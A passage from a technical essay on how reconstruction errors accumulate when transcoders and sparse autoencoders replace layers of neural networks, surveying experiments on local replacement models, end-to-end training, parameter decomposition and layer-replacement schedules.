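Every $x^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ in this loss comes from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues store the model's activations on disk, shuffle them at the token level and train on them. They use about 3 billion tokens to train their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model.

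### One forward pass

Let $h^\ell$ be the residual stream as it leaves layer $\ell$ of the original model. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes $x^\ell=h^{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}^\ell(h^{\ell-1})$ and then $h^\ell=x^\ell+y^\ell$. Write $T^\ell$ for the transcoder at layer $\ell$ and $e^\ell=T^\ell(x^\ell)-y^\ell$ for its error on the recorded input. With per-layer transcoders, the full replacement model runs as follows:

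1. The first transcoder reads $x^1$, exactly as in training. Its output is $y^1+e^1$, so the stream leaves layer 1 as $h^1+e^1$.
2. The attention in layer 2, which still has its original weights, reads $h^1+e^1$. It may copy part of the error to other tokens. Call the resulting change in its output $\delta^2$.
3. The second transcoder reads $\tilde x^2=x^2+e^1+\delta^2$. This is the first input in the pass that resembles no training example, because the training inputs contained no transcoder errors.
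4. Its output is
$$T^2(\tilde x^2)=y^2+e^2+\big[T^2(\tilde x^2)-T^2(x^2)\big].$$
5. Layer 3 receives the errors of both earlier layers, and the process repeats up to the top.

Training reduces $e^2$ but never tests the term in brackets, the transcoder's response to the altered input. That response can change abruptly. For example, a feature with a threshold of 0.50 is off if its pre-activation on the clean input is 0.49, but a shift of 0.02 raises its activation from 0 to 0.51.

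Cross-layer transcoders avoid part of this problem. Features in layer 1 always read a clean input and write directly to all 17 MLP outputs, so part of what reaches the top layer is unaffected by altered inputs in between. However, their causal structure may differ from the original model's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues note that features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other along that chain, and the shorter version would hide this.

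### How well the outputs agree

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% agreement on the top token between the 18-layer network and its replacement model on short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. They kept only cases where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so every disagreement is a wrong prediction by the replacement model. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain. Larger transcoders agreed with the original more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

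The same transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% of the variance of the MLP outputs. An open-loop score like this is little help in predicting how often the full model will fail. The 50% figure doesn't measure the effect of accumulated error alone, because some tokens might change even if every transcoder received a clean input.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) shows the role of depth more clearly. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on clean activations from CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to text labels. They then replaced more and more of CLIP's 12 layers, working back from the last, and let errors pass from layer to layer. The table gives accuracy in percent on two image collections.

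| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, cross-layer | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 61.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 10–11 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| 7–11 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| 3–11 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| 0–11 | 53.9 | 51.1 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

Replacing the last five layers barely reduced performance, but replacing all twelve reduced it by 8 to 12 points. Poor copies of the early layers don't explain this drop, because on CIFAR-100 the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the very first layers almost perfectly. Its copies were worst around layers 7 to 9, which it could replace without any loss in performance. The drop is consistent with the idea of depth as a horizon, since an error in an early layer has more layers left to pass through. However, this test can't rule out that early layers simply matter more.

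When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs only for the summary token, which CLIP uses for its final answer, accuracy stayed at its original level even with replacements in all layers. The image patch tokens still went through the original MLPs, so attention could bring nearly error-free information to the summary token at every layer. This may have kept errors from accumulating.

### Resetting to the recorded states

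To explain one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local replacement model*. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, describe the same construction for an image generator. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its states. They then make three changes:

- Each MLP becomes its transcoder minus the error recorded on this prompt, $T^\ell(x)-e^\ell$.
- Attention keeps the recorded pattern of which token reads from which, instead of computing it again.
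- Normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, keep the recorded number they divide by.

These changes make the match exact, apart from rounding. Layer 1 gives $T^1(x^1)-e^1=y^1$, so layer 2 receives its true input $x^2$ and gives its true output, and the same holds for every later layer. The correction resets the stream to its recorded state after every layer, much as teacher forcing does for text. As long as the same features stay active, the computation is linear. Researchers can then split the input to any feature into exact contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and stored errors, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*.

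The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoders are good. A transcoder that always output zero would pass the same test, because its stored error would be the MLP's entire output. A better test of the transcoders is how much of the explanation runs through the stored errors, which appear in the graph as *error nodes*. These nodes affect later features but have no inputs of their own.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt tokens through features alone. The rest of the influence starts at error nodes. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

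Freezing attention also hides what determines where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B. The graph linked the "B" in the answer to the "B" in the list of options. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on where the model attended.

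### Perturbing both models

The two models agree exactly on the recorded states, but they may respond differently to changes. Training makes a transcoder's output correct at certain points but does little to constrain its slope there. The same difficulty arises in the control problem with two systems that look identical in the recordings.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model and the local replacement model respond in the same way to a change in the residual stream. They altered it at one token in both models, then subtracted the activations from the unaltered run. This gave one vector of change per model at every later layer. If the transcoders compute their outputs by the same steps as the MLPs, the two vectors should match.

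One layer after a perturbation, its effects in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees), though this ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. The discrepancies compounded over the following layers. The direction of the effect became less accurate gradually, but its size could become catastrophically wrong.

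Larger transcoders reconstruct the recorded outputs better (the open-loop score), but their responses matched the original model's slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size. Per-layer transcoders matched the original more closely one layer later, but in the largest models their errors then accumulated slightly faster, possibly because they lack the cross-layer shortcuts.

The local model may partly cause the errors in size. In the original model, normalization divides a larger residual stream by a larger number, which limits how much a disturbance grows. The local model always divides by the recorded number, so it loses this damping. The full replacement model still has it, so the test probably overstates how fast sizes would diverge in that model.

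Another test gave a more favourable result. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model one at a time on 20 prompts, and the size of the resulting changes in later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. For each feature, they blocked knock-on effects within the first few layers, which made the test less exposed to accumulated errors. Their case studies were also lenient, because they usually changed several related features together and chose the layer range with the strongest effect. The two kinds of result are compatible if the graphs are accurate for the main short-range effects but unreliable many layers further on.

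Lin and colleagues measure a feature's effect on a chess move without chaining surrogates. They subtract the feature's contribution from the residual stream, run the rest of the forward pass normally, and record the change in the move's probability.

### When joint damage is less than the sum

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured the same surrogates with and without propagated errors. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the residual stream from itself. They trained two versions at each of several chosen layers. The ordinary version reconstructs the whole stream. The new version, ReSAE, predicts the stream from the previous chosen layer with a linear map plus a constant, and its autoencoder reconstructs only the difference between the stream and the prediction. In use, ReSAE makes this prediction from the previous chosen layer's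 reconstruction. If an earlier error reaches the next chosen layer mainly through the linear map, subtracting the prediction removes most of it, and the autoencoder receives an input closer to its training data.

In *teacher-forced replacement*, every autoencoder receives the clean state from an undisturbed run, while in *sequential replacement* each one receives a state already altered by the earlier replacements. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, the clean cross-entropy (the average log loss on the next token) was 2.260. The best teacher-forced replacement at four layers, using ReSAE with 320 active features per layer, raised it to 2.398. This lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 13%.

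Sequential replacement raised the loss much more than replacement under teacher forcing. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from Google, ReSAE raised the loss by 0.026 to 0.058 under teacher forcing but by 0.743 to 1.093 in sequence. The ordinary autoencoders raised it by 1.591 to 2.371 in sequence, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of 5 to 11. On Pythia, ReSAE also did better than the ordinary autoencoders in sequence with 160 or 320 active features, but worse with very few.

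The gap between the two modes reflects more than accumulated error. A transcoder adds its output to the residual stream, but an autoencoder overwrites the stream. Under teacher forcing, the last autoencoder therefore overwrites the errors introduced by the earlier ones, and the score depends only on the quality of the final reconstruction.

Poduval and colleagues also compared joint damage with the sum of separate damages. Let $\Delta_S$ be the rise in loss when they replace all layers in a set $S$ in sequence, and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ the rise when they replace only layer $\ell$. Their interaction measure is

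$$\mathrm{OI}(S)=\Delta_S-\sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta_{\{\ell\}} .$$

With the ordinary autoencoders on Pythia, replacing four layers together did much less damage than the sum of the damages from replacing each layer separately, especially when few features were active. The usual account of compounding suggests the opposite, since it holds that each replacement makes the next one worse.

One possible reason is that the loss saturates. Pythia chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of about 10.8. Suppose each of four replacements alone raised the loss by 3. Adding these increases to the original loss would predict a loss of 14.3, which is much worse than guessing. Once one replacement has ruined the prediction, another can make it only a little worse. Saturation should be strongest when each replacement does a lot of damage, as happens with few active features, and the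 measure was most negative in that case.

Overlap between the errors could produce the same pattern. If the autoencoders at layers 6 and 12 both lack a feature for some rare concept, the sum counts the loss of that concept twice, though the model can lose it only once. ReSAE removes some of the duplication between layers, and with 80 or more active features its interaction was much closer to zero. This fits the overlap explanation but doesn't exclude saturation, because any change that makes each replacement less harmful also reduces saturation. Measuring distances in the residual stream would distinguish the two explanations better, because those distances have no such ceiling.

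Errors can still grow with depth when the value is negative, because each single-layer damage already includes the effect of passing that layer's error through all the later original layers. The measure shows only whether replacing several layers adds harm beyond that, and a loss near its ceiling could hide such harm.

### Errors across layers and denoising steps

In an image generator, errors can build up across both layers and denoising steps. Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four denoising steps. Each step runs the whole network on the previous step's output, which is literal state feedback. The first 19 blocks of the network process text and image tokens with separate MLPs. Mazur and colleagues replaced both MLPs in 16 of these blocks with transcoders, 32 in total, and left the network's other 41 blocks unchanged. An error from the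 first replaced block can therefore grow through the later replaced blocks in the same step, then carry over into the next step.

They compared the final results for 512 prompts, before the software turned those results into pixels. The first row of the table shows the full replacement model, without stored errors. The other rows show local replacement models, each used at only one step.

| Replacement | Mean cosine similarity to the original | Mean squared difference |
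|---|---|---|
| Full, at all four steps | 0.784 | 0.479 |
| Local, at step 0 only | 0.985 | 0.025 |
| Local, at step 1 only | 0.998 | 0.0031 |
| Local, at step 2 only | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
| Local, at step 3 only | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |

The full replacement model kept the pictures' composition, objects and style, and mostly changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. Measuring how much of the difference comes from accumulated errors would also require running the model with clean inputs to every transcoder.

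The local rows are more informative about growth. A local replacement model would match the original exactly if computers didn't round numbers, so these differences begin as rounding errors. The original network does all the computation after the chosen step. Yet the squared difference is about 300 times as large when the substitution comes at step 0 as at step 3. Before squaring, the difference grows by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8 with each further step.

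If the rounding errors are about equally large at every step, the original network itself amplifies small deviations, as in the recursion $E_{t+1}=aE_t+0.01$ with $a$ around 2.6. Errors can't keep growing at that rate once they are large, since the full replacement model still produces recognisable versions of the same pictures. Even so, better transcoders alone may not stop errors from growing, because the layers and steps between them amplify the errors that remain.

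### Random or structured errors

How fast errors add up also depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose 17 layers each add an error of size $s$ and nothing amplifies or damps them. If the directions are random and independent, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically $\sqrt{17}\,s\approx4.1s$. If they all point the same way, the total is $17s$.

Some of the error is systematic and comes from the training loss. Many transcoders, including those of Mazur and colleagues, are trained with a penalty proportional to each feature's activation. In the simplest case, a single feature with activation $z$ has to reproduce a value $v$, and training minimises $(v-z)^2+\lambda z$. The minimum is at $z=v-\lambda/2$, so the output is always slightly too small. The tanh penalty reduces this bias for strong features because it levels off, and TopK avoids the penalty.

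Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. If a concept has no feature at any layer, its contribution will be missing at every layer, and the errors at different layers will tend to align.

The comparison of autoencoders on Pythia also suggests that the direction of an error matters more than its size. The ordinary autoencoders reproduced 82% to 90% of the residual stream's variance, and ReSAE only 78% to 86%, but ReSAE gave the lower loss under teacher forcing at every sparsity level. If the errors were random noise, the smaller errors of the ordinary autoencoders should have raised the loss less.

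Mazur and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For 86 target features, they calculated the shares of each feature's input that came from earlier features and from error nodes. For the 35 targets in the text part of the network, features supplied 84% on average and error nodes 3.5%. For the 51 in the image part, features supplied 46% and error nodes 30%. These shares can be negative, and random errors would push a feature down about as often as up, so an average of 30% suggests that the errors are systematic. However, this figure overstates the role of reconstruction errors, because the error nodes in these graphs also contain real features that Mazur and colleagues left out to save computation.

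Errors are also larger on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers often care most about prompts like this one, and results on ordinary text would overstate the transcoder's reliability on them.

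Adding the stored errors back repairs the output in every case, either because the errors contain information that the features lack or because they only keep the inputs to later layers similar to their training inputs. To test this, one could insert the stored error from a prompt about Paris into a run about Rome. If the output moves towards Paris, the error contains information about the prompt it came from. Training a transcoder on propagated errors could help it handle inputs distorted by earlier layers, but it could not recover information that an earlier layer has already lost.

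## Training replacement models on their own errors

Transcoders trained only on clean activations receive distorted ones when they run together. The obvious remedy is to run them together during training too, so each layer learns from the inputs it will receive in use. DAgger does this for policies by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches with the correct actions. For a replacement model, though, there is more than one candidate for the correct output on a distorted input.

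### Three targets for a distorted input

Let $M^\ell$ be the original MLP at layer $\ell$, $x^\ell$ its input in an undisturbed run, and $\tilde x^\ell$ the distorted input that reaches the transcoder on the same prompt. The transcoder could learn to produce:

1. the original layer's output on the distorted input, $M^\ell(\tilde x^\ell)$;
2. the clean output that the original layer would have produced, $M^\ell(x^\ell)$;
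3. whatever output brings the whole model's next-token probabilities closest to the original's.

Suppose the original layer doubles its input, so the residual stream after the layer is $x+2x=3x$. Earlier transcoders always add 0.1 to the layer's input, so $\tilde x=x+0.1$. Suppose also that this is the last layer and the prediction depends only on its outgoing residual stream.

| Target | Rule the layer learns | Stream after the layer | Error of the rule on a clean input |
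|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer's output on $\tilde x$ | $2\tilde x$ | $3x+0.3$ | 0 |
| Clean output | $2\tilde x-0.2$ | $3x+0.1$ | $-0.2$ |
| Final prediction | $2\tilde x-0.3$ | $3x$ | $-0.3$ |

With the first target, the layer still copies the original, so it amplifies the error and passes it on. The second target trains the layer to cancel the error's effect on its own output, although the 0.1 error itself stays in the stream. The third trains it to cancel that as well. Both corrections make the layer wrong on a clean input. A random distortion can't be subtracted this way, but the clean target still changes the rule the layer learns. If the noise has a tenth of the input's variance, the best linear rule multiplies by about 1.82 instead of 2, because a smaller factor lets through less noise.

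The third target leaves the most freedom, since only the final result counts and any layer can make the correction. Targets that specify every layer's output leave much less. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms. Two algorithms can return the same sorted list by different methods, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

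### Cancelling errors in compressed networks

Engineers who compress language models face the same choice of target. *Quantization* stores weights with fewer bits, and each layer's rounding errors change the inputs of the layers above. *QuaSAR* (2026) uses the first target. It feeds the same distorted input to the full-precision layer and the compressed one, fits a small correction to the difference, and installs the corrected layer before recording the next layer's inputs. *Quantization Error Propagation* (2025) uses the clean output as the target, so each layer also compensates for errors from earlier layers. Correcting early errors matters because later layers can amplify them. In a worst-case bound from *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026), each later block multiplies an error by up to $1+K$, where $K$ limits how strongly the block responds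 to a change in its input.

Compensation can still make things worse, as Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, shows. A layer's output contains an inherited error and a new rounding error, and the two may partly cancel. Removing the first then exposes the second. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the compensation, from 0 for none to 1 for full, and let $R_\alpha$ be the remaining error. For a fixed input and a fixed rounding error,

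$$\|R_\alpha\|^2-\|R_0\|^2=-\alpha(2-\alpha)\,d+2\alpha c .$$

$d$ is the squared size of the part of the inherited error that the layer can correct, and $c$ measures how much the new error would have offset that part. Full compensation helps only if $c\le d/2$, while half-strength compensation helps up to $c=0.75d$. When the two errors are unrelated, $c$ is zero on average, and half-strength compensation removes three quarters as much squared error as full compensation.

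Guo proves that compensation never raises the average squared output error of a linear network if the rounding errors average to zero regardless of what came before and their spread doesn't depend on the compensation. The guarantee fails for networks with ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, even when the errors meet these conditions. It also fails for fixed errors in a network of two single-number layers, which disproves a general guarantee in *Quantization Error Propagation*. Half-strength compensation still did better than no compensation in every test Guo ran on two language models with 8 billion parameters. Transcoder errors are partly systematic, so Guo's guarantee doesn't cover them, and they could cancel or reinforce one another.

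### Matching only the final output

Researchers tried the third target on sparse autoencoders before whole stacks of transcoders. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted an autoencoder into GPT-2 small and ran the rest of the frozen model. They trained the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the original token distribution and the new one, instead of minimising reconstruction error. This is called *end-to-end training*. In another version, they also trained it to keep the activations at all later layers close to the original's. The table compares three autoencoders that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts when inserted at layer 6.

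| Training target | Active features per token | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| Final token distribution | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| Final distribution and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training needed far fewer features, apparently because some of an ordinary autoencoder's features represent variation the model hardly uses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions one example, a direction that varies a lot although changing it barely affects the output after the first token.

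However, the purely end-to-end autoencoder reached the same output by a different route. Activations were much further from the original model's at every later layer, and retraining with another random seed gave quite different features. Adding the later activations to the training target largely prevented both problems. Only one autoencoder was in the model at a time, so its input contained no errors from earlier autoencoders for it to cancel. The different route therefore came from the training target alone.

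End-to-end training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders on reconstruction first and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This short fine-tuning step closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the autoencoder. It did about as well as full end-to-end training, or better, except at the sparsest setting. Small trained adapters, which alter the language model or the autoencoder's output, also reduced the gap, but adding them after fine-tuning barely reduced it further. Karvonen infers that all these methods remove the same easily corrected error.

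A fix that small may improve the output without improving the explanation. In Karvonen's tests of the features themselves, some scores rose and others fell. For one type of autoencoder, single features corresponded better to known concepts, but removing features became less effective at eliminating a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows how much progress on the two goals can differ. Its replacement for each MLP in Gemma 3 4B keeps only some of the MLP's own neurons and applies a trained linear map to their output. This produced a token distribution closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but reproduced the layers' activations much less accurately.

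### Clean inputs against propagated errors

The most direct test of training in the loop comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They kept the target the same and varied the inputs. The model was a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, and the target was always its final token distribution. They trained transcoders in three ways:

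- With *clean inputs*, all four transcoders ran together, but each read the residual stream recorded from the original model.
- With *propagated errors*, each transcoder read the stream as the transcoders below had left it.
- One layer at a time, each transcoder replaced its MLP while the other three MLPs stayed in place.

The transcoders were then tested under conditions different from those used in training. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features. Where an entry has only one number, it is the best result.

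| Training | Same conditions in the test | Different conditions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| All four, clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5, with propagated errors |
| All four, propagated errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2, with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19, one layer replaced | 0.56–0.99, all four replaced |

A rise of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%, while a rise of 2.9 to 3.5 divides it by 18 to 33. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

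Training on propagated errors cut the loss in that condition from around 3 to 0.32, as intended. But compared with transcoders trained one at a time, which are the better baseline, it removed only about half the damage or somewhat more.

Those separately trained transcoders also give a rough measure of compounding. The separate damage averaged 0.13 to 0.19 per layer, which sums to 0.52 to 0.76 over the four layers. The joint damage was 0.56 to 0.99. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same settings, the joint damage exceeded the sum by only 8% to 30%. In that case, most of the damage came from the four separate errors adding up. Poduval and colleagues had found joint damage below the sum in their autoencoders. However, errors have little room to grow in a four-layer model, so this result is weak evidence about models with dozens of layers.

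### Did the transcoders learn to compensate?

A transcoder that copied its MLP exactly would do equally well in every column of the table. The transcoders trained on propagated errors did badly when those errors were absent. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned both the MLP's computation and a correction for the transcoders below, which they call a compensatory strategy. Similarly, the doubling layer trained with the second or third target learns corrections that help only when the expected error is present.

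This reading is plausible, but the transcoders trained on clean inputs failed by an even wider margin, and they cannot have learned to correct distorted inputs because they had never received any. Unfamiliarity with such inputs may explain part of the failure. Because all four transcoders trained together on one final prediction, a later one could also have learned which mistakes an earlier one makes on a given prompt and how to offset them, even though both read clean states.

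The transcoders trained one at a time had the same target and also read clean inputs, but they could not learn to depend on one another. When all four ran together, they raised the loss by less than 1, compared with about 3 for the jointly trained set. This suggests that joint training on a shared output causes much of the fragility, whether or not errors propagate during training.

The comparison leaves out the closest counterpart to DAgger, which would train each transcoder on propagated inputs, with the original MLP's output on those inputs as the target. This target would not reward the transcoder for cancelling earlier errors. The drawback is that a sparse transcoder would use some of its limited features on distorted inputs that the original model never processes. The cross-condition test also did not include ordinary transcoders trained to match each layer's output, so its result for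 clean inputs does not directly apply to them.

### Why parameter decomposition stays steady

Bushnaq and colleagues included their own alternative to transcoders, *adversarial parameter decomposition*. It splits each of the model's weight matrices into simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta .$$

Each piece reads one direction of the input, $v_c$, and writes one direction of the output, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A separate network takes the activations on a given text as input and assigns each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1.

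Training then multiplies every piece by a number between its importance $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 is left unchanged and a piece with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The final token distribution should stay close to the original's for any permitted combination of multipliers. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser searches for others that move the distribution as far from the original's as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces low. In the 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token.

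The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whether the inputs were clean, errors propagated, or only one layer was replaced. Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons why the increase was similar in all three cases. First, training removes pieces of the decomposition both randomly and adversarially, which exposes the model to many kinds of disturbance, including ones that resemble both clean and propagated inputs. Second, the pieces add up to the original weights and use the original nonlinearities, so the decomposition is a part of each MLP's computation, whereas a transcoder is a different function that imitates it.

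The method itself trains in the loop. Weakening a piece in one layer changes the next layer's inputs, and the training target is the final output. So neither propagated errors nor an end-to-end target is enough to make a surrogate fragile. The variety of the disturbances probably makes the surrogate more robust, as noise during demonstrations does for a cloned policy. The requirement that the pieces add up to the real weights probably helps too.

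The decomposition was steadier, but with clean inputs it raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.23 for transcoders with 16 active features. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as an expected consequence of faithfulness. Increases of this size are substantial. In a separate test, removing all pieces of zero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

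The decomposition also quickly lost its robustness to adversarial removals. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the optimiser's search and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a decomposition that fails this badly has not isolated everything that matters.

Bushnaq and colleagues developed the method that scored best for stability and also chose the tests, but another of their results favours ordinary transcoders. They trained each method twice with different random seeds and measured how closely the learned directions matched, on a scale where 1 means identical. Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output scored 0.81, end-to-end transcoders scored 0.44, and the decomposition's two sets of vectors scored 0.48 and 0.52. They are unsure how much this matters because a network may have several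 equally good decompositions. The low score for end-to-end transcoders agrees with what Braun and colleagues found in autoencoders.

### In what order to replace the layers

Training on propagated errors is difficult in practice because every update to an early layer changes the inputs to later layers. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) compared four replacement schedules with equal computing budgets. They wanted to turn one kind of network into another, for instance by replacing GPT-2's attention layers with recurrent networks. They first trained the new parts to produce activations similar to the original's, then trained the finished network end to end on its task.

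| Schedule | What trains at each stage | GPT-2 to recurrent network, perplexity (lower is better) | ResNet-18 to plain MLP, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | The newest layer and all earlier replacements | 50.6 | 62.1% |
| Joint | All replacements at once | 57.7 | 58.0% |
| Independent | Each layer alone, on the original's clean inputs | 100.9 | 45.1% |
| Sequential | Only the newest layer, with earlier replacements frozen | 121.4 | 30.7% |

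The original networks scored 37.5% and 69.7%. The independent schedule is open-loop, so its layers face a covariate shift when they are combined. The sequential schedule resembles forward training from imitation learning, since each layer learns on the inputs it will receive in the finished network. It still did worst in both conversions, perhaps because the frozen earlier layers had already lost information that later layers needed. But when Subramaniam and colleagues converted a large GPT-2 into a small one, sequential replacement beat independent replacement on one of two similarity measures and did slightly worse on the other.

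Performance clearly improved when earlier replacements could keep adapting, but this is weak evidence that the replacements are faithful to the original network. Progressive replacement worked almost as well when the original network was untrained (perplexity 58.3, accuracy 60.9%). An untrained network has no learned mechanism to copy, so much of the benefit must have another source, perhaps a better starting point for the final training.

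### Unfaithful transcoders from clean training

Small models in which the true mechanism is known show that open-loop training doesn't necessarily yield faithful transcoders, even if joint training in the loop rewards compensation.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model with known features. On clean inputs, the transcoder reproduced the model's outputs almost perfectly, with a normalised reconstruction error of 0.01. But the directions its features wrote were far from the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Autoencoders did worse on both measures.

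Olah built a case in which the transcoder learns a shortcut. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two ReLU units per coordinate:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Most training inputs were random, but about 5% were the same point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. The transcoder learned a feature that detected $p$ and output the whole answer for it, though the original model treats $p$ like any other input. The sparsity penalty favours memorising because the memorised answer takes one active feature at $p$, whereas copying the original model's method takes three.

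At $p$ itself, the output looks right. But a small change to the second coordinate also changes the transcoder's first output, which in the original depends only on the first coordinate. Olah's proposed remedy is to match slopes as well as outputs, by penalising

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Random directions give a cheap estimate of this penalty. In the toy problem it removed the memorised feature, though it left some others slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models. Their neurons take part in many features at once, which would add small slopes that have nothing to do with the features active on a given input.

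Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step. Consider a two-layer network that computes $(a\text{ XOR }b)\text{ AND }(c\text{ XOR }d)$, where the inputs are $+1$ or $-1$ and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer computes $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduces both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activate on one of the four input combinations for which $i=1$ and write the final answer directly, replacing the two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders can't do this, because their first-layer features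 don't write to the second layer's output.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors, so writing equally strongly to four layers only doubles the penalty for writing to one. Activating a separate feature in each layer would quadruple it. The chain of Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder shortened may be an example in a real language model, although nobody knows the true mechanism there.

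Correct predictions on new inputs are too weak a standard for anyone who wants to know how a model reaches its answers, since repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product by different steps. One could argue that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, since a single layer could compute this Boolean function. Researchers can at least test that standard, and the lookup table is likely to fail it. For $a=3$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original gives $i=2$ because a large $e$ makes up for the missing $g$ and $h$. Nothing in the 16 training inputs would lead a lookup table to do this.

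Edits to internal states should also count as new inputs, because researchers use replacement models to predict what removing a feature will do. For example, when $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, $i=1$. If someone then sets $e$ to zero between the layers, the original model's answer drops to 0, but the cross-layer transcoder's stays at 1 because its first layer has already written the answer.

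## World models: prediction errors over time and policies that exploit them

A world model predicts an environment's next state and can simulate a whole episode by taking its own predictions as input. Evaluating OpenVLA, an open robot policy, took 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this workload as a reason to move robot tests into world models.

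Developers also train policies inside world models, where bad actions do no real damage. Language models can simulate an environment in text. In Anthropic's auditing tool Petri (2025), one model simulates the users and tool outputs that another model encounters during a safety test. If a simulated list of files contradicts an earlier one, the tested model is interacting with a computer that could not exist, and its behaviour may not predict how it would behave on a real one.

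Testing a fixed policy involves only state feedback, while training one inside the model adds optimisation feedback.

### How prediction errors build up

Let $F(s,a)$ be the true next state and $f(s,a)$ the model's prediction. Suppose the prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$ in every state that the real environment visits. Suppose also that moving the input state by some distance moves the prediction by at most $L$ times that distance. Such an $L$ is a *Lipschitz constant* of the model. The model and the real environment start in the same state and receive the same actions. If $E_t$ is the distance between the real state $s_t$ and the predicted state $\hat s_t$, then

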